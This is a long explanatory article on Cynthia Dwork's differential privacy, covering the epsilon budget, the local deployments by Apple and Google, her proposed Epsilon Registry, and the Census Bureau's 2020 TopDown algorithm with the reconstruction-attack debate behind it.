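# Cynthia Dwork on differential privacy in practice: Apple, Google and the 2020 US Census

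## What differential privacy promises and why Dwork speaks of a budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for published statistics. The result of an analysis must be almost equally likely whether or not the data include any one person. Cynthia Dwork, now a professor of computer science at Harvard, devised it in 2006 with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith, while she worked at Microsoft Research. In *Dwork awarded 2026 Japan Prize*, Harvard's engineering school says she received the award for differential privacy and her work on fairness.

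A data holder meets the guarantee by adding a controlled amount of random error, or noise, to what it publishes. Google and Apple use the method to collect statistics from browsers and phones, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 Census. "The census was always our primary motivating scenario," Dwork said in The World's *This algorithm could keep your census data ‘future-proof’* (2019). In June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce ordered the Bureau not to add noise to its statistics. Dwork urged scientists to oppose the order in *An American privacy emergency* (2026).

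### Why accurate statistics can expose people

A hospital or census office wants to publish how many people have some trait without revealing who they are. Removing names is not enough. A researcher once found the Massachusetts governor's medical records in an "anonymized" file by matching birthdate, sex and zip code with the voter rolls, which specialists call reidentification. Answering only questions about large groups also fails. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) give the example of asking how many people in a database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both groups are large, but the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

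In *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that blurring every answer a little is not enough to protect privacy. They modeled a database as a string of secret bits, one per person, where a 1 could stand for a positive HIV test. An analyst may pick any group and ask how many 1s it contains, and the data holder gives an answer that is off by at most some amount E.

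Dwork gave a short version of their attack in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* (2011). The attacker asks how many 1s there are in every possible group of people, then discards every conceivable database that disagrees with any answer by more than E. The true database passes this test, so at least one candidate remains, and any remaining candidate is close to the truth. For the group of people whose true bit is 0, the candidate's count and the true count are both within E of the data holder's answer, so they differ by at most 2E. Wrong guesses cannot cancel out because every true bit in the group is 0, so the candidate is wrong about at most 2E of these people. The same holds for the people whose bit is 1, so the attacker gets at most 4E people wrong in total. With 10,000 people and answers that are never off by more than 24, the attacker makes at most 96 mistakes and gets more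 than 99 percent of the bits right.

Nobody can ask about every possible group in a population of 10,000. But Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that uses random questions, and the number it needs grows only a little faster than the population. It works whenever the errors stay well below the square root of the population, which is 100 in this example. Ordinary sampling error is roughly that size, so noise small enough for a statistician to ignore is too small to protect anyone against that many questions. Computer scientists call this a reconstruction attack because it works back from published figures to individual records. The Census Bureau later tried one on its own 2010 tables. Dwork usually summarizes the problem by saying that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. She and Roth stress that this applies to every method of protecting data, including differential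 privacy.

Dinur and Nissim thought they had sounded the "death knell" for private data analysis, Dwork told Julia Angwin, editor-in-chief of the news site The Markup. Dwork had been thinking about the email service Hotmail, which had about 500 million users. No one could ask such a database 500 million questions before the operator noticed and shut them out, so she asked Nissim what would happen if the data holder cut off the questions early. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004), Dwork and Nissim showed that if the number of questions stays well below the number of people, the data holder can add enough noise to hide each individual and still keep that noise smaller than the sampling error.

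### The 2006 definition

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that no one should be able to learn anything about a respondent from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. Suppose someone knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. They can then work out Turing's height from a table of average heights, even if he is not in the data. Since he would be exposed either way, Dwork concluded that it is more sensible to compare a person's risk when their record is in the database with their risk when it is left out.

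Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006), turned that comparison into a formula. In today's notation, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and for any set S of possible results. D and D′ can trade places, so one person's record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any result by more than a factor of e^ε. The probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices. The formula contains no term for what an attacker already knows, and for that reason Dwork calls the guarantee future-proof: a commercial database that appears ten years later does not weaken it. (The 2006 paper used the term "ε-indistinguishability". Michael Schroeder suggested the present name, according to the journal version by Dwork, McSherry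 and colleagues (2017).)

Epsilon is thus a cap on privacy loss, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy. Suppose an insurer consults the published statistics before deciding whether to cover an applicant, and the chance of rejecting her would be 1 in 1,000 if her record were not in the data. The table shows the most that including her record could change that chance.

| ε | e^ε | Highest chance of refusal with her record included |
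|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20 in 1,000 |
| 15 | about 3.27 million | practically certain |

When ε is 15, the cap has no practical effect, because an event with one chance in a million could become a near certainty without violating it. In 2011 Dwork wrote that she tended to think of ε as 0.01 or 0.1, or in some cases about 0.7 or 1.1.

Dwork's standard illustration of what the cap covers is a smoker. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of a smoker named Mary go up. They would have gone up even if she had stayed out of the study, so the finding harmed her (or helped her, if it got her to quit), but taking part did not. A small ε keeps the insurer from working out from the tables that Mary herself has cancer, which does not follow from facts about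 smokers in general.

This line between population and person is a choice rather than a mathematical result. Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) acknowledge this in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, writing that learning about a population is "declared not to be a privacy breach". The definition does not protect a smoker who wishes insurers had never heard of the link. The argument for drawing the line there is that a medical study from which we learned nothing about smokers would have no purpose.

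### Noise in a single count

The 2006 paper also gave a method for publishing a count. The data holder first works out how much one person can change the count, which is at most 1, and then adds a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution's curve peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Adding or removing one person shifts the curve by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The typical error, measured as the standard deviation, is √2/ε.

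At ε = 0.5 that comes to about 2.8 people, and 19 times out of 20 the published figure is within 6 of the true count. For a place with 500 inhabitants, the figure will usually be between 494 and 506, and few users would care about the difference. For a place with 10, it will usually be between 4 and 16. The noise is the same size in both places because it depends on ε and not on the population. Small groups therefore need a larger ε, and so weaker privacy, to get the same percentage accuracy as large ones, and much of the later argument over the census stems from this.

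For other statistics, the data holder scales the noise to the largest change that one person could cause. A table that sorts a town into age groups may contain dozens of counts, but adding or removing one person changes only one of them, so each count needs no more noise than it would if it were published alone.

### How losses add up

When the same people appear in several published results, their privacy losses add up. The probability of the first result can change by a factor of up to e^ε₁ and that of the second by up to e^ε₂, so the probability of the pair can change by up to their product, e^(ε₁+ε₂). The sum holds even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing the first answer. It also holds across institutions, so if two hospitals each publish statistics at ε, a patient of both has a total loss of up to 2ε.

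The word "budget" already appears in the 2006 paper. A privacy loss budget is the total ε that a data holder allows itself to spend on everything it publishes from one dataset. In 2019 Dwork and colleagues gave the example of a budget of 2. The data holder can spend it on two computations at ε = 1 each, or on three, one at 1 and two at ½. If these are all simple counts, the first plan yields two figures with a typical error of 1.4 people each. The second yields one figure with an error of 1.4 and two with an error of 2.8. Splitting the same budget equally among a hundred counts would raise the error to about 71 people in each. Once the budget is spent, the data holder answers no more questions about the dataset.

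If a data holder adds fresh noise to every answer, an attacker can repeat a question many times and average the noise away. The same bookkeeping prevents this. Under a fixed total of ε = 0.5, two answers to the same question must each carry twice the noise of a single answer. Their average has a typical error of 4 people, which is worse than the 2.8 from asking once.

Dwork compared this to X-rays when she spoke to Angwin. Each image adds to a patient's lifetime exposure, so a doctor asks whether it is worth the extra dose. Each published statistic likewise gives off a little "privacy eroding radiation", and a more accurate statistic gives a higher dose. The comparison works well for accumulation but less well for harm, because doctors have long experience of how much radiation makes people ill, and nobody has comparable evidence on how much ε leads to harm.

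The budget requires a data holder to put the trade-off between accuracy and privacy into numbers, but it does not determine what those numbers should be. Dwork has treated that as a policy or social choice from the beginning. In the 2006 paper ε is "a parameter chosen by policy", in 2011 she called its selection a social question, and in 2019 she and her coauthors called it a "significant social choice". They suggest that people might accept weaker protection for the sake of a cancer cure, or where contracts and laws also restrain those who use the data. In 2011 she also raised a difficulty with no obvious solution, which is that privacy losses accumulate over a lifetime and across many databases. Even an agency that chooses its own ε carefully cannot know how much privacy its respondents have already lost through other organizations' use of their data.

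### What the method does not do

Dwork and colleagues call differential privacy the wrong tool for studying outliers, because it hides whether they are present, and a poor one for small datasets. Depending on ε, it may also hide important differences in small subpopulations. They insist that this is "actually a feature", since a result that would change when one person leaves the data exposes that person. Dwork told Angwin that outliers are often those most in need of protection. Both points are correct, but they do not help a user who needs to know about a group of ten people. For small datasets, the 2019 paper recommends legal limits on who may see and use the data, provided the purpose justifies the risk.

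The guarantee does not cover other harms. If a government builds a database of identifiable health records without asking anyone, it has intruded on people's privacy before it publishes any statistics, and no value of ε undoes that. ε also does not restrict what people do with the findings. An insurer may raise every smoker's premium, and a clinic may change what it tells patients who are deciding whether to have children. The guarantee is also weaker for facts that several people share. For a group of k people the cap becomes e^(kε), so at ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.6 for one person and about 12 for a family of five.

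### Why small values of ε compare and large ones do not

Dwork and her coauthors argue that systems can be ranked by ε, the measure of privacy loss, only when ε is small. In their thought experiment, humans and ghosts work, fall ill and grow old in the same way, but ghosts have no records in any database. An attacker has 50 years to find out whether a certain 50-year-old is a human or a ghost. She knows everything about the target that a database could hold, and she may run clinical trials and enroll whomever she likes. If the total ε over all those years is small, she still cannot tell. This is true for any data and any algorithm, so equal small values of ε mean equal protection.

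With a large ε, the attacker may well find out, and the actual protection depends on what else the system reveals. Suppose someone wants to know how many people in a database floss. One procedure publishes each person's name and habit, and another publishes only the exact total. Neither adds noise, so ε is infinite for both, yet the first exposes everybody and the second hardly anyone. Dwork and colleagues note that noisy versions of the two procedures can behave much like the originals at a very large finite ε. A high ε therefore leaves a system's safety unproven, but does not show that the system is dangerous. A system with an ε of 14 could protect people better in practice than a different system with an ε of 6, and no one could tell this from the two values alone.

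The 2019 paper gives no exact threshold between a small ε and a large one. Its argument relies on e^ε being close to 1 + ε, which is nearly exact at 0.1, rough at 1 (2.72 against 2) and far off at 3 (20 against 4). Even when ε is small, two systems' values are comparable only if the systems protect the same thing. A film service might apply a small ε to each film a customer watches, or to the customer's whole viewing history. Per-film protection hides whether the customer watched a particular film, but it does not hide a lasting taste for pornography.

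## Apple, Google and Dwork's call to publish epsilon

A census office that adds Laplace noise to its counts first collects everyone's true answers. Google and Apple instead chose local differential privacy, in which each browser or phone adds noise to its own data before sending it. The company never receives the true values, so users do not have to trust it with them. However, the resulting statistics are much less accurate, because the total contains noise from every user.

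### Randomized response

Local differential privacy grew out of randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s for questions that people may not want to answer truthfully. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives the example "Are you a member of the Communist party?" Each respondent secretly flips a fair coin. On tails she tells the truth. On heads she flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A member therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and a non-member with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, so ε, the cap on privacy loss, is ln 3, or about 1.1.

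If a share p of the respondents are members, the expected share of "yes" answers is p/2 + 1/4. When 40 percent say "yes", the estimate for p is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30 percent. A person who said "yes" then has about a 56 percent chance of being a member, so she can still plausibly deny membership.

With 10,000 respondents, the estimated number of members has a typical error of about 87 people. A trusted data holder that collected the true answers and added Laplace noise at the same ε would typically be off by 1.3 people. Local differential privacy therefore suits companies with millions of users. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that at ε = ln 3, a company needs a million reports to detect an answer that 1 percent of users give, and 100 million to detect one that 0.1 percent give.

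Answering the same question repeatedly also weakens the protection. If someone flips new coins every day and 75 of her first 100 answers are "yes", the chance that her true answer is "no" is about 1.4 in 10²⁴.

### Google's RAPPOR in Chrome

Google designed RAPPOR to collect the same information repeatedly without this problem. Malicious software often changes a browser's homepage or search engine without the user's consent, and Google wanted to know which sites it was sending people to. By 2014 Chrome was collecting daily reports from about 14 million users who had agreed to share usage statistics.

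Chrome converts the homepage address into a string of 128 bits. Two hash functions (fixed rules that turn any text into a position in the string) determine which bits are set to 1. Chrome then replaces each bit with a random bit with probability 0.75 and stores the result permanently. For every report it adds fresh noise, sending a stored 1 as a 1 with probability 0.75 and a stored 0 as a 1 with probability 0.5. Someone who averages many reports can recover only the stored string, which is already noisy. The fresh noise makes it harder to use that string as an identifier for the user.

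A single report has an ε of 0.53. The formula that Erlingsson and colleagues prove gives a limit of about 2.04 for any number of reports on the same homepage. The limit weakens if a user's setting keeps changing in a predictable way, or if one person reports from several devices. In 2017 Google put Chrome's ε at 2 in most cases, with a lifetime ceiling of 8 to 9, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*.

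The analysis found 31 unexpected homepage domains. Google could identify a domain only if more than about 14,000 users reported it, so the method could detect widespread hijacking but not rare cases.

### Apple's daily budget

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use local differential privacy on its phones and computers. It wanted to learn which new words and emoji people typed, which deep links (links to a particular page inside an app) they used, and which lookup hints were useful in its Notes app. It did not publish its ε.

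Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked out the privacy loss from the software. They decompiled the code, read its configuration files, experimented with its settings and inspected the reports the computer prepared for Apple. Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, and the code blocked anything higher. But the software could send several items a day, and their privacy losses add up.

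| Data | ε per item | Items per day | Maximum ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep links | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Deep links did not yet work on Macs, so the maximum epsilon there was 6 a day in practice. On iPhones running iOS 10.1.1 it was 14, because the settings allowed only one new word a day. The software renewed the privacy budget every day and carried over any unused amount. Tang and colleagues found no overall limit, so a Mac user's total epsilon could reach 180 in 30 days. They also found that a test version of iOS 11 raised the daily maximum by at least 29.

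Francis reports in *Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow* that theoreticians generally agree that an ε below 0.1 is very safe and one below 1 is probably acceptable.

Apple replied that users had to opt in, and it disputed how far it could link any data to a particular person, Wired reported. It also objected that the researchers had added up the privacy losses as if it could link all of a user's reports. Adding them up is correct for anyone who can link the reports. Apple removes identifiers, which makes linking harder, and Tang and colleagues themselves called for research on how much this helps. But users must then trust Apple not to link their reports, and local differential privacy is supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

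### How seven organizations chose ε

Dwork had begun asking organizations about such choices before the Apple findings appeared. Between July and October 2016, she, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed 11 people at seven organizations by telephone, for about two hours each. They knew of no other organizations using differential privacy at the time. Three of the seven were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research.

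Dwork and colleagues found no agreed way to choose ε. One organization had a total privacy loss budget of 0.1, while another was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Some organizations ran simulations to find an ε that gave them useful results, and others started from the accuracy of an earlier system. Only one put privacy before usefulness, by asking how an attacker might identify people from repeated reports, setting ε to prevent that and then checking the accuracy.

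The interviewee with the budget of 0.1 called it "an arbitrary choice", but it was the strictest value anyone mentioned, so an arbitrarily chosen budget can still be strict.

Several interviewees also had trouble explaining to colleagues why they insisted on a total budget and why they had to stop answering questions once it was used up. One organization's privacy team had doubted that the method would work at all because it "sounded too much like magic". Simulations that showed noisy results converging on the right number persuaded people better than theorems did.

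### The Epsilon Registry

A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy with an ε so large that it protects almost nobody. Dwork and colleagues call this "privacy theatre" and compare it to the term "privacy policy", which reassures customers even when the policy gives them little privacy. They want experts to be able to expose companies that use a high ε or a privacy budget that keeps resetting, as Apple's did.

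Their remedy is a public Epsilon Registry, which Dwork and Mulligan had proposed by 2017. Organizations would have to answer seven questions for each dataset. The last column of the table shows how much of this information Tang and colleagues could establish about Apple from outside the company.

| Item | What the organization discloses | Apple on macOS 10.12.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of loss | How one person's data can reach or affect others, for example through audience counts given to advertisers | Reports sent to Apple |
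| Unit protected | Whether the guarantee covers one event or a person's whole history | One emoji, word or other item |
| ε per datum | The privacy loss for each protected unit | 1 or 2 |
| Burn rate | The loss per person over a day, month or year | Up to 6 a day |
| Retirement | The total loss at which the organization stops using the data | No overall limit |
| Variant | Which version of the definition applies, since some allow a small probability of failure, called δ | Hard to verify from compiled code |
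| Justification | How and why the organization made these choices | No public explanation |

Researchers would also have to report the privacy loss from analyses they abandoned. Suppose a researcher publishes one statistic if the Speaker of the House is in the data and a different one if not. Even if both statistics are differentially private, the choice between them reveals whether the Speaker is in the data.

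Dwork and colleagues want a law to require disclosure because they doubt that companies will volunteer it. Companies may believe that secrecy makes attacks harder, or that customers could not interpret the details. A precise public statement also takes work to keep accurate and creates legal liability if it is wrong. Yet disclosure would be a small burden, because a company must already know its ε and can reveal it without exposing anyone's data.

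Dwork and her coauthors place their proposal among "right to know" laws, which open companies' practices to scrutiny by the wider public and not only by customers. Some other disclosure laws, such as those on calorie labels and company finances, mainly help people decide what to buy or invest in. Dwork and her coauthors accept that the general public may not understand the registry and expect regulators, researchers and competing companies to use it. It would also let organizations learn from one another, which the interviews suggested they rarely did.

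### Objections to relying on ε

Publishing ε can draw attention away from other choices that matter just as much. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, warn that transparency can create "undue focus" on the numbers that are easiest to discuss. Their example is a messaging app that adds noise to data on which animated images people send. Users cannot learn from ε that the company alone decides what to collect and how much noise to add.

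This objection applies more to the registry's name than to its contents. Dwork and colleagues say that ε is necessary but not sufficient, and most of their questions concern something other than ε. Cummings and Sarathy recommend those questions as the starting point for an audit.

The objection that ε may greatly overstate the risk is harder to answer. The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows everything except one person's data, which many users of statistics consider unrealistic. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines gives an invented example of a hospital that trains a model on patient records and calculates an ε of 42. A better method of adding up the losses lowers this to 21 without any change to the model. Further analysis shows that the ε for a single visit is 7 and three-quarters of the patients made only one visit. A registry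 that listed only "42" would make the system look far worse than it is.

But an ε of 7 is a weak guarantee. In the worst case, an attacker who starts with a 10 percent suspicion about someone could become more than 99 percent certain. Ted defends large values when the realistic alternative is an older method with no mathematical limit on privacy loss. He adds that systems with a large ε have resisted practical attacks surprisingly well, though the data are limited and researchers do not fully understand why.

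Apple's system provides some evidence on the other side. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple’s data collection scheme revealed* reports that researchers at Imperial College London showed how an attacker could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings despite Apple's use of differential privacy. Companies with a large ε therefore cannot assume that the real risk is small. The dispute is a reason to publish the results of attacks alongside ε, but the registry's seven questions do not explicitly cover them.

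### Disclosure in 2025 and 2026

Several public collections have followed Dwork's proposal. The Oblivious Privacy Deployments Registry records the settings of systems in use, Desfontaines keeps an informal list, and the Wikimedia Foundation documents how it protects its page-view statistics. These efforts lack the legal force that Dwork and her coauthors wanted. According to *We Need a Standard*, a 2026 paper by Dibia, Lu and colleagues, the collections also have gaps, such as not always making clear what unit the guarantee protects.

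The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees in 2023. Their lead author, Joseph Near, also worked on the 2026 study, and he and his coauthors report that there is still no standard for disclosing the settings.

In 2024, Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts from 10 organizations about a privacy label modeled on food labels. Their design has a simple summary on top and technical details underneath. Eight experts stressed the unit of privacy, and one pointed out that companies may claim to protect each user when they protect each device. Someone with a phone and a laptop would then lose twice as much privacy as the label suggested.

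The experts agreed that a label should include ε but disagreed on what counts as a good value. Their suggestions ran from 0.001 to 20. Five favored 4 or less, one said that anything above 10 was "basically no privacy", and another would accept up to 20 for complex data. Readers can therefore use a label to see which value a company chose, but not yet to judge whether it is acceptable.

Google was relatively open about Chrome from the start. It published RAPPOR's algorithm and the settings for the homepage study in 2014, and it released related code that outsiders could check. Apple has since disclosed much of what Tang and colleagues had to extract from its software. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, as archived in February 2022, lists an ε of 4 for emoji, with one report a day; 4 for lookup hints and keyboard suggestions, with up to two reports a day; and 2 for the types of health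 data that people edit, with one report a day. Apple says it stores the reports without identifiers or internet addresses and deletes them within 18 months.

The permitted privacy loss for emoji had thus risen from 1 a day on macOS 10.12.3 to 4 a day. Apple's disclosure lets outsiders see this increase without reverse-engineering the software, but it did not keep ε low.

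## The 2020 Census and the objections of demographers and redistricting users

The Census Bureau had a harder task than Apple or Google because it has to publish detailed figures for every neighborhood in the country without revealing anyone's answers. Title 13 of the US Code forbids any publication in which a particular person's data "can be identified", and employees who break this rule risk fines and prison. An expert panel points out in the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) that the law does not define "identify". The word might cover only names and addresses, or it might also cover age and race. The Bureau takes the broader view, and much of the dispute over the 2020 Census depends on whether it is right.

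### Swapping and the attack on the 2010 tables

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which Abowd and Hawes (2023) describe in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*. The Bureau picked out households that would be easy to recognize, such as those on small blocks or those that differed from their neighbors, and exchanged their records with those of nearby households. In 2000 and 2010 the two households had to have the same number of people and of adults, so each block kept its true total and voting-age populations. The Bureau never published the swapping rate, but boyd and Sarathy (2022), in *Differential Perspectives*, infer from the Bureau's technical presentations that the rate was between 2 and 4 percent nationally in 2010.

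The Census Bureau collected about 1.5 billion pieces of information in the 2010 Census and published about 150 billion statistics from them. Dinur and Nissim's theorem implied that publishing so many statistics put respondents' privacy at risk. Between 2016 and 2018, a team led by John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist, tested that risk by trying to reconstruct individual records from the published 2010 tables.

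The team treated the published counts as equations and had a computer find a list of people that satisfied them. This produced a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308,745,538 people in the census, but no names. The team then matched these records by block, sex and age to commercial databases that contain names. A check against the confidential records showed that the team had found the correct race and ethnicity of 17 percent of the population, or about 52 million people. When the team used the Bureau's own names and addresses instead of the commercial data, the figure rose to 58 percent, or roughly 180 million, according to Hullman's *Shots taken, shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

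### Whether chance explains the matches

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper compared this experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021), they simulated how many matches random guessing would produce and concluded that chance could account for most of the experiment's matches.

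A simplified example shows why this is plausible. Suppose there are 160 equally common combinations of sex and age. In a block with 100 residents, a combination picked at random will fit at least one of them 47 percent of the time. In a block with nine residents, the chance is only 5 percent. If broader age bands cut the number of combinations to 40, the chance in the smaller block rises only to 20 percent.

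Abowd and Hawes report that 74 percent of the reconstructed records in blocks with fewer than ten people matched the confidential records on sex, age, race and ethnicity. Across all blocks, the figure was 91.8 percent. In both figures, the age of anyone over 21 counts as correct if it falls in the right band, usually five years wide. Chance is a poor explanation for the matches in small blocks, though it may explain many in large ones.

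Race is also easy to guess on a block where nearly everyone is the same race. The Bureau's best reply concerns residents of other races, for whom that guess is always wrong. The table shows the Bureau's later results using commercial data.

| Group | Matched on block, sex and age | Race and ethnicity also confirmed | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a usable record | 60.2% | 24.8% | 41.2% |
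| Only person of their sex and age on the block | 23.1% | 21.8% | 94.6% |
| Same, but not of the block's most common race or ethnicity | 13.7% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The first row supports Ruggles and Van Riper, since an attacker who trusted every match would be wrong more often than right. The last row does not, because the reconstructed records were right in 89 percent of the matches, while a guess based on the block's majority would be wrong for everyone in that row.

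Ruggles also doubted that anyone could use the reconstructed records. He wrote that an investigator who realized that most of them were wrong would give up "the pointless exercise". Dwork and six other researchers then examined whether an attacker could tell the right records from the wrong ones, in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick et al., 2022). They accept that a match rate means little without a baseline, and note that critics had dismissed the Bureau's first figure, 46 percent, for lack of one.

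Their program starts with random invented records and adjusts them until their totals come close to the published tables. Each run produces a somewhat different list, and the researchers rank records by how often they appear across many runs. A record that appears often is probably hard to leave out while still matching the tables.

They tested the program on one census tract from each state and on 300 blocks. The real records are secret, so they used artificial ones that the Bureau had released. As baselines, they used guesses based on the makeup of the nation, state, county and tract. When the program did not have to identify each person's block, more than 90 percent of its top-ranked records were correct, even in a list half as long as the number of distinct records in the tract. It did better than every baseline except one that used half of the tract's own records, and it beat that one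 too when it started from the same records. They ran all of this on a desktop computer.

So an attacker can often tell which records to trust. The check is simpler where only one set of records fits the published tables, because anyone can confirm that it is right. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a Bureau finding that this is the case in 65 percent of blocks. Dwork and her coauthors did not try to attach names to the records, which they treat as a separate problem. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata* (2023) reports experiments in which their ranking did not help with reidentification. The National Academies panel knew of no case in which an outsider had reidentified anyone from the swapped tables. It also complained that the Bureau had not published its full method five years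 after the experiment.

### How the TopDown algorithm works

The Bureau decided to replace swapping because of the attack. In 2018 it announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 Census, and it built the TopDown algorithm to do this. The algorithm works in four steps.

1. It turns the confidential records into counts for every combination of characteristics. The redistricting data have 252 combinations: 63 racial categories, Hispanic or not, and adult or child.
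2. It adds random noise to the counts at each level of geography, including the nation, states, counties, tracts and blocks. Each level uses up part of the privacy loss budget.
3. It adjusts the national counts so that they are whole numbers, none is negative and all of them add up. It then makes the state counts add up to the national ones, and continues down to the blocks. This is post-processing.
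4. It converts the block counts into a list of artificial individual records, which the Bureau's existing software turns into tables.

A few figures stay exact: each state's total population, the number of housing units on each block, and the number and type of occupied group quarters on each block, such as prisons and dormitories. The published population of any county, town or block can differ from the count. Block populations had stayed exact under swapping.

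The TopDown algorithm measures large areas separately and adjusts the block counts to match, so large areas stay accurate while single blocks remain noisy. Adding noise only to the blocks would have been simpler, but the errors would have built up. If each block count had a typical error of 3 people, the total for 10,000 blocks would have a typical error of 300.

### Why post-processing moves people into empty places

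The noise in step 2 is as likely to be positive as negative, so it doesn't systematically raise or lower the counts for any type of place. The bias comes from step 3. Four empty blocks and a town of 100 people can serve as an example.

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
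| Noisy count | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 100 | 100 |
| Negatives removed | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 | 105 |
| Total restored | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 95 | 100 |

The noisy counts for the four blocks still add up to zero. Replacing the negative numbers with zeros adds five people, which the program has to subtract elsewhere, and in this example it subtracts them all from the town. A least-squares adjustment would share the correction among the positive counts and leave the town with about 98, but it would still move people from the town to the empty blocks.

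Abowd and Hawes acknowledge that post-processing raised small populations and lowered large ones. They say that tuning made the effect small compared with other census errors but could not remove it. They attribute the effect to the requirement for individual records, not to differential privacy. At a 2019 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020), the mathematician Daniel Goroff made the same point and suggested giving researchers the unbiased data, including negative numbers. The distinction matters for judging differential privacy, but it did little to help a town whose published population had been lowered.

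The Bureau set the requirement because its other software needed individual records and because it expected negative or fractional population counts to confuse the public and the courts.

The program also processed people and housing separately, which led to impossible results. Some blocks had residents but only vacant homes, and others had fewer people than occupied homes. For Full Stack Economics' *Why the 2020 census has 9 fake people in a single house*, a reporter contacted the owner of the only house on one block. Five people lived there, but the census showed 14. One-house blocks are the extreme case, and the Bureau advises users to combine blocks.

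### How ε rose from 4 to 17

In October 2019 the Bureau released demonstration data, made by running 2010 records through an early version of the new system. It set ε at 4 for the tables on people and 2 for those on housing. Users found large errors, and the Bureau raised ε in several steps. The redistricting files of August 2021 had an ε of 17 for people and 2.5 for housing, or 19.5 in all. The more detailed tables of May 2023 brought the total to 53. The National Academies panel notes that the Bureau never set a total for the whole census, although a privacy loss budget is supposed to have one.

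At ε = 17, the cap e^ε is about 24 million, though the Bureau used a variant of the definition that also allows a tiny probability of exceeding the cap. In 2011, Dwork had in mind ε values of about 1 or less. A paid expert witness for the Bureau's opponents told reporters, "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless."

This goes further than Dwork's published position, which is that a large ε leaves a system's safety unproven. In June 2021 she signed a public defense of the Bureau's change of method, but it contains no opinion on the value of ε. Specialists in differential privacy would not fully endorse the system, according to boyd and Sarathy, because they could not examine the counts from before post-processing, which Dwork and others had asked the Bureau to release.

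If the mathematical guarantee is weak, the remaining evidence of privacy protection comes from attacks. The Bureau repeated its attack on three versions of the 2010 data, each protected in a different way. It assumed the attacker already knew everyone's block, sex and age from the confidential file. The TopDown version had a total ε of 40.

| | 2010 swapping | Heavier swapping | TopDown |
|---|---|---|---|
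| People correctly reidentified | 75.5% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
| Correct matches for people unique on their block by sex and age and not of its most common race or ethnicity | 81.4% | 33.4% | 24.0% |
| Error in the number of people under 18 | 0 | 256 | 10 |

On these figures, the new method protected people better than heavier swapping and did much less damage to the data. But the figures covered only one kind of attack, and a better attack could reveal more. The National Academies panel said it lacked the information to assess these comparisons and doubted that the high values of ε "provide much actual protection".

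### What users lost

Opposition began well before the Bureau set the final values. Ruggles led a task force at the University of Minnesota that prepared *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Scientific Research* (Ruggles, Anderson and colleagues, 2018), and in 2019 he and others called for more formal testing before the Bureau went ahead. At the workshop that December, researchers showed that entire American Indian and Alaska Native communities had disappeared from the demonstration data.

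Errors were largest for places that do not fit neatly into the Bureau's hierarchy of counties, tracts and blocks. About 40 percent of incorporated places cross tract boundaries, so the Bureau has to add up their populations from smaller areas. It reorganized the hierarchy to reduce the errors for these places and for tribal areas. Abowd and Hawes report that in later tests on 2010 data, the average error in total population fell to 3.6 people for incorporated places and 2.7 for minor civil divisions such as townships.

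This is a small error for most towns, and the Bureau argues that ordinary counting mistakes are larger. Many users still object because they consider a town's population an official count that the government should not alter at all. The panel recommended publishing unaltered totals for all governmental units in 2030.

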